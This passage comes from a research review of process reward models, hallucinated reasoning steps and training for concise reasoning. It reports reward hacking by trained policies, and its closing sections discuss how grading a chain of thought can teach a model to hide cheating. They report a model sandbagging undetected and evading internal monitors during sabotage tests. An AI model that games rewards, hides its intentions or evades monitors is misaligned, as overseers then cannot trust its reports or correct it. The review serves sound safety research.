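| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM's lead is larger without answer checks than with them, which suggests that its own rewards provide much of the benefit that PURE gets from the checks. But the individual results are noisy. On AIME 2024, CRM scored 43.3% without answer checks and 33.3% with them, a difference of three problems.

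Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a known reward-shaping result that certain extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best. The result normally requires the extra rewards to cancel out by the end of a response. CRM's don't, because they add up to the reward model's estimate of success. Without answer checks, the policy is still maximising this learned estimate and could exploit it by finding a way to inflate it.

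CRM also does little against harmless hallucinations, because its training treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct. The pen chain ends at the right answer, £8, so it would train CRM to accept an invented surcharge, and the low score of 0.10 in the example would be unlikely in practice. Linking step rewards more closely to the outcome controls filler, but it also brings back the main weakness of outcome supervision.

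### Scoring the whole chain

A developer can avoid combining step scores by having the PRM judge every step and then using only its final verdict. This is the "verdict on the whole solution" in Rahman and colleagues' table. Adding true but useless steps or moving the boundaries between steps should leave the verdict unchanged.

Accuracy with this reward depended heavily on the quality of the PRM. It reached 41.1% when the PRM explained its judgement of each step, 34.0% when it labelled steps without explanations, and 33.5% when it gave only a verdict. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM that gave explanations had scored slightly lower than the one without them. A PRM's score on a fixed set of solutions is evidently a poor guide to how well it will withstand a policy trained against it.

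As with outcome supervision, every step in a response gets the same advantage, so the reward doesn't distinguish bad steps from good ones.

### Retraining the reward model

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy learns to write text unlike the PRM's training data. Retraining the PRM on the policy's latest responses should help, though the best evidence comes from a task other than maths. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to compare two responses and explain which is better. A correct choice earns an outcome reward, plus a process reward if the main points of the explanation match those of a human critique.

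Human critiques exist for only some of the training data, so a second reward model predicts the process reward for the rest. When Wang and colleagues froze this model, its accuracy gradually declined as the policy changed. Updating it at each training iteration kept it accurate, and the policy performed about as well as one trained with human critiques throughout. The full method took 26% more time per training step for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 17% more for a 32-billion-parameter one.

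They also withheld the process reward whenever the choice was wrong. Without this condition, training stagnated or declined in its later stages. According to the published averages, the condition added two percentage points (64.8% against 62.8%), but the seven test scores behind the first figure actually average 63.4%, so the gain is about 0.6 points. In maths, the same condition would remove the reward for replying "Thank you." but not for repeating true sentences before a correct answer.

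Retraining would probably be harder in maths, because a maths PRM needs labels for steps that nobody has seen before. A human critique of two fixed responses remains valid however the policy's explanations change. Prime, a maths method, avoids the need for new step labels by updating its reward model from the correctness of final answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests it averaged 44.5%, less than PURE with both answer checks and a fixed PRM.

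### How long do the remedies last?

The published runs are short given how late some failures appear. One of Rahman and colleagues' reward models, which judged only final answers and had no format checks, seemed to work normally until step 400 and then collapsed suddenly. A 200-step test would have missed this failure and PURE's collapses at steps 270 and 365.

The evidence for clipping and differences is relatively good because Gao and colleagues report the final model after five passes through the data, by which point the standardised scores had already failed. PURE's combination of the minimum rule and occasional answer checks was stable in runs planned for 500 steps on the Qwen2.5-Math models, but the collapse with doubled rewards suggests its stability depends on the balance between the two. CRM clearly outlasted an ordinary PRM and PQM, but both failed early, so the comparison doesn't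 show how CRM would behave in a much longer run.

PURE's accuracy figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so even the PRM-only version, which ended up giving empty replies, scores 49.3%. A developer could also stop training at that checkpoint, but would need problems with known answers to identify it, because the PRM's reward was still rising when the model began to fail.

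## Do the penalties remove errors or move them?

Training against false claims can remove them. In one experiment on long factual replies, the number of unsupported claims per reply halved while the number of supported ones rose. But most studies measure only the part of the response they penalise, so they can miss errors that move elsewhere. The table lists four places an error could appear after training removes it from the penalised chain.

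| Where the error goes | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| The final answer | Write a sound chain that reaches £8, then answer £8.80 |
| Steps left out | Write only "The pens cost £8", with no division |
| A less informative reply | Reply that the price depends on how many pens you buy |
| Problems outside the training data | Assume packs of three when a question doesn't give the pack size |

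### The final answer

Researchers have to mark the chain and the answer separately, and check whether the two agree, to detect errors that move into the answer. Yao, Liu and colleagues did part of this in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), using SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. They had another model check each model's wrong answers for two faults. In a think-answer mismatch, the answer differs from the chain's conclusion. For example, one chain concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, but the model then answered Fred Hager. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same faulty line of thought, sometimes until it runs out of space.

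| Training | Model | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reasoning chains, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 4.6% | 4.3% | 17.8% | 14.7% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.0% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% |

Mismatches appeared in fewer than 5% of wrong answers, even for the worst model. Most wrong answers therefore had some other cause, such as a false claim already in the chain. The count covers only wrong answers, so it excludes Miracle Steps, where a correct answer follows a broken derivation. The models also differ in size and family, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a step penalty. There still seems to be no controlled study of whether step penalties make mismatches more common.

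Repetition complicates the counting of hallucinated steps. A chain that states one false claim ten times contains ten hallucinated steps but only one mistake. Training could cut the count by 90% just by stopping the repetition, without correcting the false claim.

Yao and colleagues also compared factual accuracy across training methods. The four models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning alone usually lowered accuracy, in the worst case from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models trained only by imitation lost 0.4 to 9.6 points, averaged across the two sets.

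These comparisons are between released models, and some are loosely controlled. The one for Qwen3-32B compares a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it doesn't show the effect of training. Only one of the four favourable comparisons, for GLM-4-Z1-32B, started from a base model, with gains of 0.6 and 2.7 points. A model that repeats itself until it runs out of space is also marked wrong, so lower accuracy doesn't always mean more false claims.

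According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Li and Ng instead found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination, even after imitation. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. R1 beat V3 on short questions, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in long replies, where evidence supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. Anyone who used only one of these tests would be wrong about the direction of the change on the other.

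Training can also improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) reports that search agents trained with reinforcement learning became better calibrated and more selective about when to answer, but their reasoning became less grounded. In the FaithRL experiments, GRPO improved answers, but fewer reasoning chains were free of hallucinations.

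An error left in a chain may affect later answers too. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), models' recall of hallucinations that outcome rewards had reinforced rose by 4.83% on average, compared with 0.17% for hallucinations that received no training signal. Recall rose even for false facts that the model retracted immediately. Rewarding a hallucination also made the model 7.23% less likely to abstain from it later. Outcome supervision would therefore reinforce the false £8.80 in a pen chain that corrects itself and ends at £8. This is a reason to penalise hallucinated steps even when they don't make the answer wrong.

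Training for shorter chains can make the answer itself less reliable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a monitor that reads only the chain can detect that a change to the input has changed the answer. Faithfulness by this measure mostly fell after training with three different length rewards, mainly because final outputs became less consistent, not because the chains lost information. The loss may be avoidable, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for faithfulness and efficiency can improve both, by its own measures, without lowering accuracy.

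### Steps left out

A PRM that scores each step for truth can't detect a missing one. It could give full marks to a chain that consists only of "The pens cost £8". *Mind the Gap* (2025) looks at the transitions between steps. It defines a function $V$ that is true if a transition is sound and sufficiently detailed. A chain contains a "thought leap" if

$$V(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \text{False} \quad \text{for at least one pair of adjacent steps } (s_k, s_{k+1})$$

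The same test applies to the transition from the question to the first step, which is where the one-sentence pen chain fails.

Another option is to list what a solution has to cover. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* measures the share of a task's requirements that a chain addresses. Chains missed requirements in 44.5% of the coding tasks, making this the most common source of failure. The length of a chain was a poor guide to whether it was complete. Researchers could often remove a few steps without harm from a chain that covered the requirements, but adding steps to an incomplete chain rarely helped unless they dealt with the missing requirement.

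Leaving out a needed step may also lower accuracy more than keeping an unnecessary one. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered partly written reasoning chains and had 13 models complete them. Skipped steps lowered the accuracy of small models by about 10%, while extra steps lowered accuracy by 0 to 6%. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that developers should usually keep a step they are unsure about, at least with small models.

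Penalties are most likely to remove checks, because a check that finds no error looks unnecessary. Under the length penalty in *Leash* (2025), the frequency of expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" on AIME problems fell from 9.38 to 3.62, then rose to 3.69. *Leash* concludes that the model dropped excessive checking and kept what it needed. Word counts can't establish that, because they don't distinguish a check that catches a mistake from one that confirms a correct result.

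*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) more informatively counts checking words before and after the correct answer first appears. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased both counts. If a brevity penalty reduced only the second, that would be fairly good evidence that it was removing surplus checks. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that models overuse checking, and cites earlier work in which checks after a candidate answer rarely changed the result. But a rare correction can still be worth having if a wrong answer would do serious harm.

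Researchers could test directly whether training for brevity preserves necessary checks by planting mistakes in partly written reasoning chains and comparing how often the model catches them before and after training. None of the concise-training experiments described here reports this comparison, so the evidence that the checks survive is indirect and comes mainly from stable accuracy.

### Less informative replies

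A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims, or by making safe ones that don't answer the question. The share of true claims rises either way. To distinguish these cases from a real improvement, researchers need to count the supported and unsupported claims and judge whether the reply is useful.

Chen and colleagues, at Meta, did all of this. They generated 7,000 questions that call for long factual replies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled responses to each of 3,000 questions, then trained with GRPO on the other 4,000. An automatic checker called VeriScore split each reply into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. If it found support for $F$ of $T$ claims, the reply earned:

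$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term rewards precision, the share of claims with support. The second rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the reply over a reference model's reply, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep replies relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the researchers' model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so its reply was precise and detailed but hardly about him.

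The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
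| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the paper's main result, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and supported claims rose by 23%. The abstract attributes this to a three-part reward, but the figures come from the version that rewarded only precision and relevance. In the version that also included a small reward for detail, the hallucination rate fell by 22.1 points and supported claims rose by about 40%.

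Replies contained fewer errors in both versions. In the version with precision and relevance, the average number of unsupported claims per reply fell from 22.1 to 10.8. These replies also contained more supported claims on average, and GPT-4o slightly preferred them, so neither padding nor evasion explains the better precision. However, the number of supported claims barely changed on two of the six sets. The original model's six published scores for detail average 24.1, not 23.5, which would make the overall gain in detail about 20%.

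Rewarding precision alone made replies less relevant but, surprisingly, not less detailed. Chen and colleagues warn that a model can get perfect precision by stating a single fact, but their formula largely prevents this because it adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. One true claim scores 1/2, while 18 true claims out of 20 score 18/21, or about 0.86. Without the added 1, the single claim would score higher.

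Responses did lose detail in the imitation stage, where precision rose by 10.9 points but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. It reached 67.8% precision after the imitation stage, almost the same as GRPO's 68.1%, but GPT-4o preferred its replies only 37.8% of the time, a weakness that precision alone would not have shown.

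Chen and colleagues used different models for the training rewards and the final tests, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned one checker's mistakes. No humans checked the results, however. VeriScore also scored only the final reply, not the reasoning chain, so the experiment isn't process supervision and doesn't show whether the chains became more accurate.

A model can also withhold an answer, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks confident errors together with accuracy on questions the model is known to be able to answer. Training the model to abstain when uncertain reduced confident errors and left that accuracy roughly stable. Before training, the model wrongly answered at high reasoning effort 41% of the questions it abstained on at low effort, compared with 12% afterwards. Measuring abstention at only one effort level would have missed this drop.

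### Problems outside the training data

Accuracy on maths tests can stay stable while a model gets worse at something else. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, looked for such losses by comparing models trained for shorter reasoning with their original versions. One test, the unanswerable part of FaithEval, consists of questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, and a model succeeds if it points this out. The table shows success rates for the two variants of L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control reasoning length. The last column shows the original model with "Be concise." added to its instructions.

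| Model | Original | L1-Exact | L1-Max | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 73.4% |

Training hurt the smallest model's results much more than prompting did, but slightly improved Qwen3-8B's. Model size may not be the only reason for this difference, since L1-Exact shortened DeepScaleR's responses on this test by 65% and Qwen3-8B's by only 29%. But L1-Exact also lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%.

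Zeng and colleagues show that such losses aren't inevitable. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs in which the preferred response was both shorter and better. Its reasoning on two maths tests became 19.3% shorter with no loss of accuracy, and its FaithEval score fell by less than a point. But none of the methods they tested targets individual unnecessary steps, and there appears to be no controlled study of whether a step-level penalty for redundancy raises or lowers factual error.

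The nearest is an experiment by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They trained four models of 4 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable questions and questions with missing information. Their reward, SURE, penalises reasoning that continues after the chain has identified what is missing. If a chain has $n$ sentences and first mentions the gap in sentence $k$, the reward is:

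$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. A 20-sentence chain that first mentions the gap in sentence 5 and ends in a correct abstention earns about 0.63. Ending the chain at sentence 6 would raise this to 0.92, but keeping all 20 sentences and delaying the mention until sentence 19 would raise it to 0.98. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for such delays and found that the models had shortened their chains without delaying the mention.

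| Training reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens, answerable | Tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | 1,055 | 1,261 |
| Correctness only | −2 points | 1,068 | 1,170 |
| Correctness and total length | −9 points | 275 | 243 |
| SURE | −3 points | 689 | 591 |

All three rewards made the models better at abstaining, so penalising surplus reasoning didn't make them guess instead. SURE preserved accuracy much better than the length penalty. But the length penalty shortened chains far more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from targeting the surplus sentences.

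If a length penalty is too strong, a model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, average length fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. By this formula, the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. On GSM-Hard, a more difficult set unlike the training data, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, a relative loss of 47% compared with 34% on GSM8K. The original chains were already short, so they probably contained little to remove. The paper also ran this test as a baseline for a rival method. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) likewise found that stronger length penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length, including on competition problems outside the training set.

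In other experiments, concise reasoning carried over well to new kinds of task. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) trained only on maths, and responses became shorter on a range of other tasks, often without loss of performance. The paper attributes some of its accuracy gains to fewer responses being cut off at the length limit. The same effect could help explain a result in *ExpThink* (2026), where training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths raised its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 16.0% to 25.4%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model may simply have learned to finish its answers. Its rise from 38.8% to 44.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is better evidence of a real gain. Zhen and colleagues also tested their redundancy penalties on science and coding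 problems, but say that more open-ended tasks still need testing.

Average accuracy can miss some effects of a length penalty. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, for example, one model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with over 12,000. But when they sampled many answers per problem, the most common answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning grew longer, even though individual answers became more scattered. Shortening the reasoning can therefore improve single answers while making a majority vote less accurate.

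### Prompting for brevity

Experiments that ask models for a short reply measure the effect of an instruction, although they are sometimes taken as evidence about training. In *Phare* (2025), instructions to be concise significantly affected 11 of 17 models' resistance to misinformation, with falls of up to 20%. The paper suggests that a short reply leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. No training took place, so the effect would presumably disappear if the instruction were removed.

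Zeng and colleagues' results show why prompting for concision and L1 training aren't interchangeable. On Qwen3-8B, prompting lowered the FaithEval score, while L1 training raised it. The prompt also didn't reliably shorten responses. On the test of harmful requests, "Be concise." increased Qwen3-8B's average response from 682 to 880 tokens.

### Which measurements would separate the two?

A study would need at least the following, before and after training:

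1. The number of distinct false claims in the chain and in the reply, as well as their share, for right and wrong answers alike.
2. How often the answer contradicts the chain's conclusion.
3. How often the chain skips a needed step, and how often the model catches a planted mistake.
4. The number of supported claims in the reply, its relevance, and the abstention rate on questions the model can answer.
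5. Results on harder problems, factual questions and unanswerable questions outside the training data, with several samples per question.

A test of whether the penalties remove errors or move them would also need a comparison model trained on the same data without the step penalty. For brevity penalties, it would need a second comparison model, trained with an ordinary length penalty that produces chains of similar length. The judge should be different from the one that supplied the rewards, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

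Concise-training studies nearly always report accuracy and token counts. Chen and colleagues cover the fourth item well, apart from abstention, but leave out the chain. The Harbin team's FaithRL study covers both chains and answers, but reports the share of hallucinated sentences rather than their number. The second and third items are most often missing. Without them, readers may be unable to tell whether a model has stopped making mistakes in its working or has only stopped showing the working where it makes them.

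## Should a model's private reasoning be graded at all?

Grading a model's private reasoning can make its steps more accurate, but it may also teach the model to leave out the reasoning a monitor most needs to see. A model's chain of thought is private when users see only its reply. In 2023 OpenAI promoted step-by-step grading as good for safety, but its 2026 training guidelines reportedly advise developers to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. One compromise is to grade only the written solution, as DeepSeek has done with mathematical proofs.

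### OpenAI's 2023 argument

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI argued that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, and expected it to make reasoning easier to interpret.

In the announcement, OpenAI also discusses the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. A high tax discourages developers from using the method. Process supervision had done better even on final answers, so OpenAI called its tax negative, at least in mathematics. OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold in other subjects.

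OpenAI had not yet tested the main claim, because it kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. Endorsing a chain also means judging its text, so an endorsed chain may not be faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

### Checkable steps in chart reasoning

Charts suit step rewards because a program can compare much of the reasoning with a reference table of the chart's data. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, train small models to state the type of chart, rebuild its data table, and then derive the answer. Their method, Chart-RVR, adds up these rewards, with adjustable weights on the last three:

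| Part of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if every part is present and readable |
| Length | 1 if the response has 150 to 400 tokens |
| Answer | 1 if correct, with a 5% tolerance for numbers |
| Chart type | 1 if it matches the reference |
| Data table | Up to 1 for column headings and 1 for cells, plus 0.5 for a valid format |
| Derivation | Up to 1 for the first three steps and 1 for the rest, according to their similarity to a reference derivation |

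Suppose a chart shows pen sales for three months, and the model misreads March. One of the six cells in its table is wrong, so the response loses about 0.17 points before weighting. If the question concerns only January, the model can still earn the full answer reward. GRPO gives the whole response one advantage, so training doesn't single out the false cell.

The derivation reward is less direct because it compares embeddings, so a step that reads 14% off the chart instead of 21% may still score well. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the training datasets had no reliable chart types, tables or derivations to use as references. The researchers therefore had a larger model generate all three, and gave it both the question and the correct answer. The rewards for chart type and table thus measure agreement with that model, including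 any mistakes it made, and the small model learns to imitate explanations from a model that had been given the answer.

The next table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its training included charts from ChartQA and PlotQA but none from EvoChart or ChartQAPro.

| Training and prompt | ChartQA | PlotQA | EvoChart | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer only | 82.0% | 80.5% | 48.7% | 25.7% |
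| None, structured reasoning | 73.1% | 52.7% | 29.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating reference chains | 83.1% | 74.2% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Imitation, then final-answer rewards | 84.2% | 77.5% | 45.1% | 24.9% |
| Chart-RVR | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.4% | 28.4% |

Chart-RVR's advantage over final-answer rewards is small on familiar kinds of chart but reaches 8.2 points on EvoChart. Sinha and colleagues say it beats direct answering on all six of their test sets, but it scores 1.8 points lower on PlotQA.

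The Chart-RVR paper also measures hallucination, as the share of numbers in the early steps that match nothing in the chart's reference table. On EvoChart, the share was 31% for the untrained model, 26% after imitation and 18% after Chart-RVR. On ChartQA, it fell only from 11% after imitation to 10% after Chart-RVR. The paper doesn't report the share for the model trained with final-answer rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the step rewards.

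The measure is also lenient, because a number passes if it is within 5% of any cell in the table. In one of the paper's examples, a question depends on the third-highest line in a chart, and the imitation-trained model picks China instead of the United States. A value read accurately from China's line would still pass as grounded.

Chart-RVR's reconstructed tables are harder to explain, because training rewarded tables that matched the references, yet by the paper's error measure they were worse than the untrained model's on four of five test sets. On EvoChart the error rose from 0.99 to 1.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst. The trained model cited fewer unsupported numbers, but it made more mistakes in the tables that were supposed to support them.

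### Two meanings of "monitorable"

Sinha and colleagues call reasoning "monitorable" when it is structured, checkable and understandable to users, and when a reader can trace an error to a particular step. GPT-4o rated how well each chain broke down into checkable steps, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chart-RVR averaged 4.36, against 3.12 for imitation and 3.58 for a version without the derivation reward. The higher rating is unsurprising, because the derivation reward trains the model to write in the form that GPT-4o was rating.

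OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves that intention out. Chart-RVR's results are relevant to detecting mistakes but provide little evidence about concealed intentions.

They also don't establish that the chains are faithful. A model could write out a correct table and then ignore it, taking its answer straight from the image. To find out, researchers could change a number in the table and see whether the answer changes. Sinha and colleagues leave a related experiment, repairing a faulty step, to future work. Their models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so the accuracy gains may not carry over to larger ones.

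### The risk of training a model to hide

Rewarding the chain of thought acts directly on what the model writes but only indirectly on the computation behind it, so it may make the chain look sound without making it faithful. OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that penalising bad intentions in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide them instead of giving them up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said people there had suspected this since at least 2023 (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

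A model has the strongest incentive to hide cheating when the developer rewards both its reasoning chain and its answer. If cheating earns the answer reward and admitting it lowers the chain's score, the model gets the highest total by cheating without mentioning it. Hidden cheating would gain nothing if only the chain earned reward, but training on PRM scores alone produced replies such as "Thank you." One of the remedies was to add answer checks, which also create the conditions for hidden cheating.

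OpenAI now recommends penalising cheating without penalising a model for admitting it in its reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, ideally including a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about the run's risks. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that under the guidelines automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

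Taken literally, the guideline rules out using a PRM to train a private chain, even if the PRM looks only for invented surcharges. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, and they do not rule out monitors that read the chain without feeding a reward back into training. OpenAI expects to revise them.

### What happened to monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

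These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It suggests the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It calls preserving monitorability a core research goal but says auditors also need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

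The decline continued in a later model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

The overview doesn't explain the fall, and the training guidelines came out after Astra's release, so the figures can't show whether leaving the chain of thought ungraded protects monitorability. A more capable model may be better at controlling what it writes.

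A model's architecture can also affect how readable its reasoning is. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until their models' reasoning became unreadable. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

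Companies can also grade chains of thought by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. The exposure makes these models' chains weaker evidence of what ungraded reasoning looks like, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

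### DeepSeek's practical objection

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists them as an unsuccessful attempt, partly because a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Researchers have since trained with sentences, paragraphs and blocks of tokens as steps, so this difficulty doesn't rule out the method, but SWAP's accuracy varied with the size of its blocks.

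They also found it hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. The Qwen team's filtered labels partly address this problem, though its released PRM still missed almost half of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. In Chart-RVR, a program can check chart types and tables, but only against references that another model generated, which may be wrong.

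The last objection in the DeepSeek-R1 paper is that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. PURE and similar remedies have kept training stable for a few hundred steps on small models, which is encouraging, but those runs were far smaller than R1's.

Guo and colleagues still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but judged that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also warned that their failures don't mean the approach can't work.

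A cheaper and more accurate PRM would address most of these concerns, but not the concern that a model will learn to hide its reasoning. It might make that problem worse, because a more effective grader puts more optimisation pressure on the text of the chain.

### Grading only the written solution

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek grade the proof that a model presents and leave the reasoning before it ungraded. They chose proofs partly because a theorem often has no final answer to check. A second model, the verifier, reads each proof, describes any faults and gives it a score:

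| Score | Quality of the proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or missing details |
| 0 | A fatal error or a serious gap |

Mathematical experts scored a set of model-written proofs, and the verifier learned by reinforcement learning to predict their scores. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the reward for accuracy is:

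$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This formula lets a verifier hallucinate without penalty. Suppose a solution to the pen problem omits the division and deserves 0.5. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but criticises a surcharge that isn't in the solution would still earn full marks.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's full reward multiplies the two judgements, along with a check on its format:

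$$R_{\text{verifier}} = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier would now get little or no reward for the complaint about the surcharge, even if its score were right. After this training, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier measured that quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

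The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. This rewards honest admissions of error, which a grader that penalises admissions in the chain would discourage.

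As the proofs improved, experts found it harder to label them. Shao and colleagues then ran the verifier on each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults the verifier reported. By the last two rounds of training, this procedure had replaced human labelling.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a compute-heavy search, in which the model wrote many proofs for each problem, checked them and refined the best ones. Solution grading is therefore compatible with very strong proofs, but the results don't show how much it contributed and how much the search did.

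The method does address missing steps, because a proof that skips a necessary argument loses marks. But the rubric doesn't penalise repetition, and false or needless steps in the private chain lower the score only if they affect the proof. A developer who wants a shorter chain could still apply an ordinary length penalty, which depends only on the number of tokens.

Solution grading does not remove all pressure on the chain either. The same network writes both texts, so a habit it learns in one may carry over to the other. A model that earns reward for never expressing doubt in its solutions could leave doubts out of its private reasoning too.

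### Is a false step like a bad intention?

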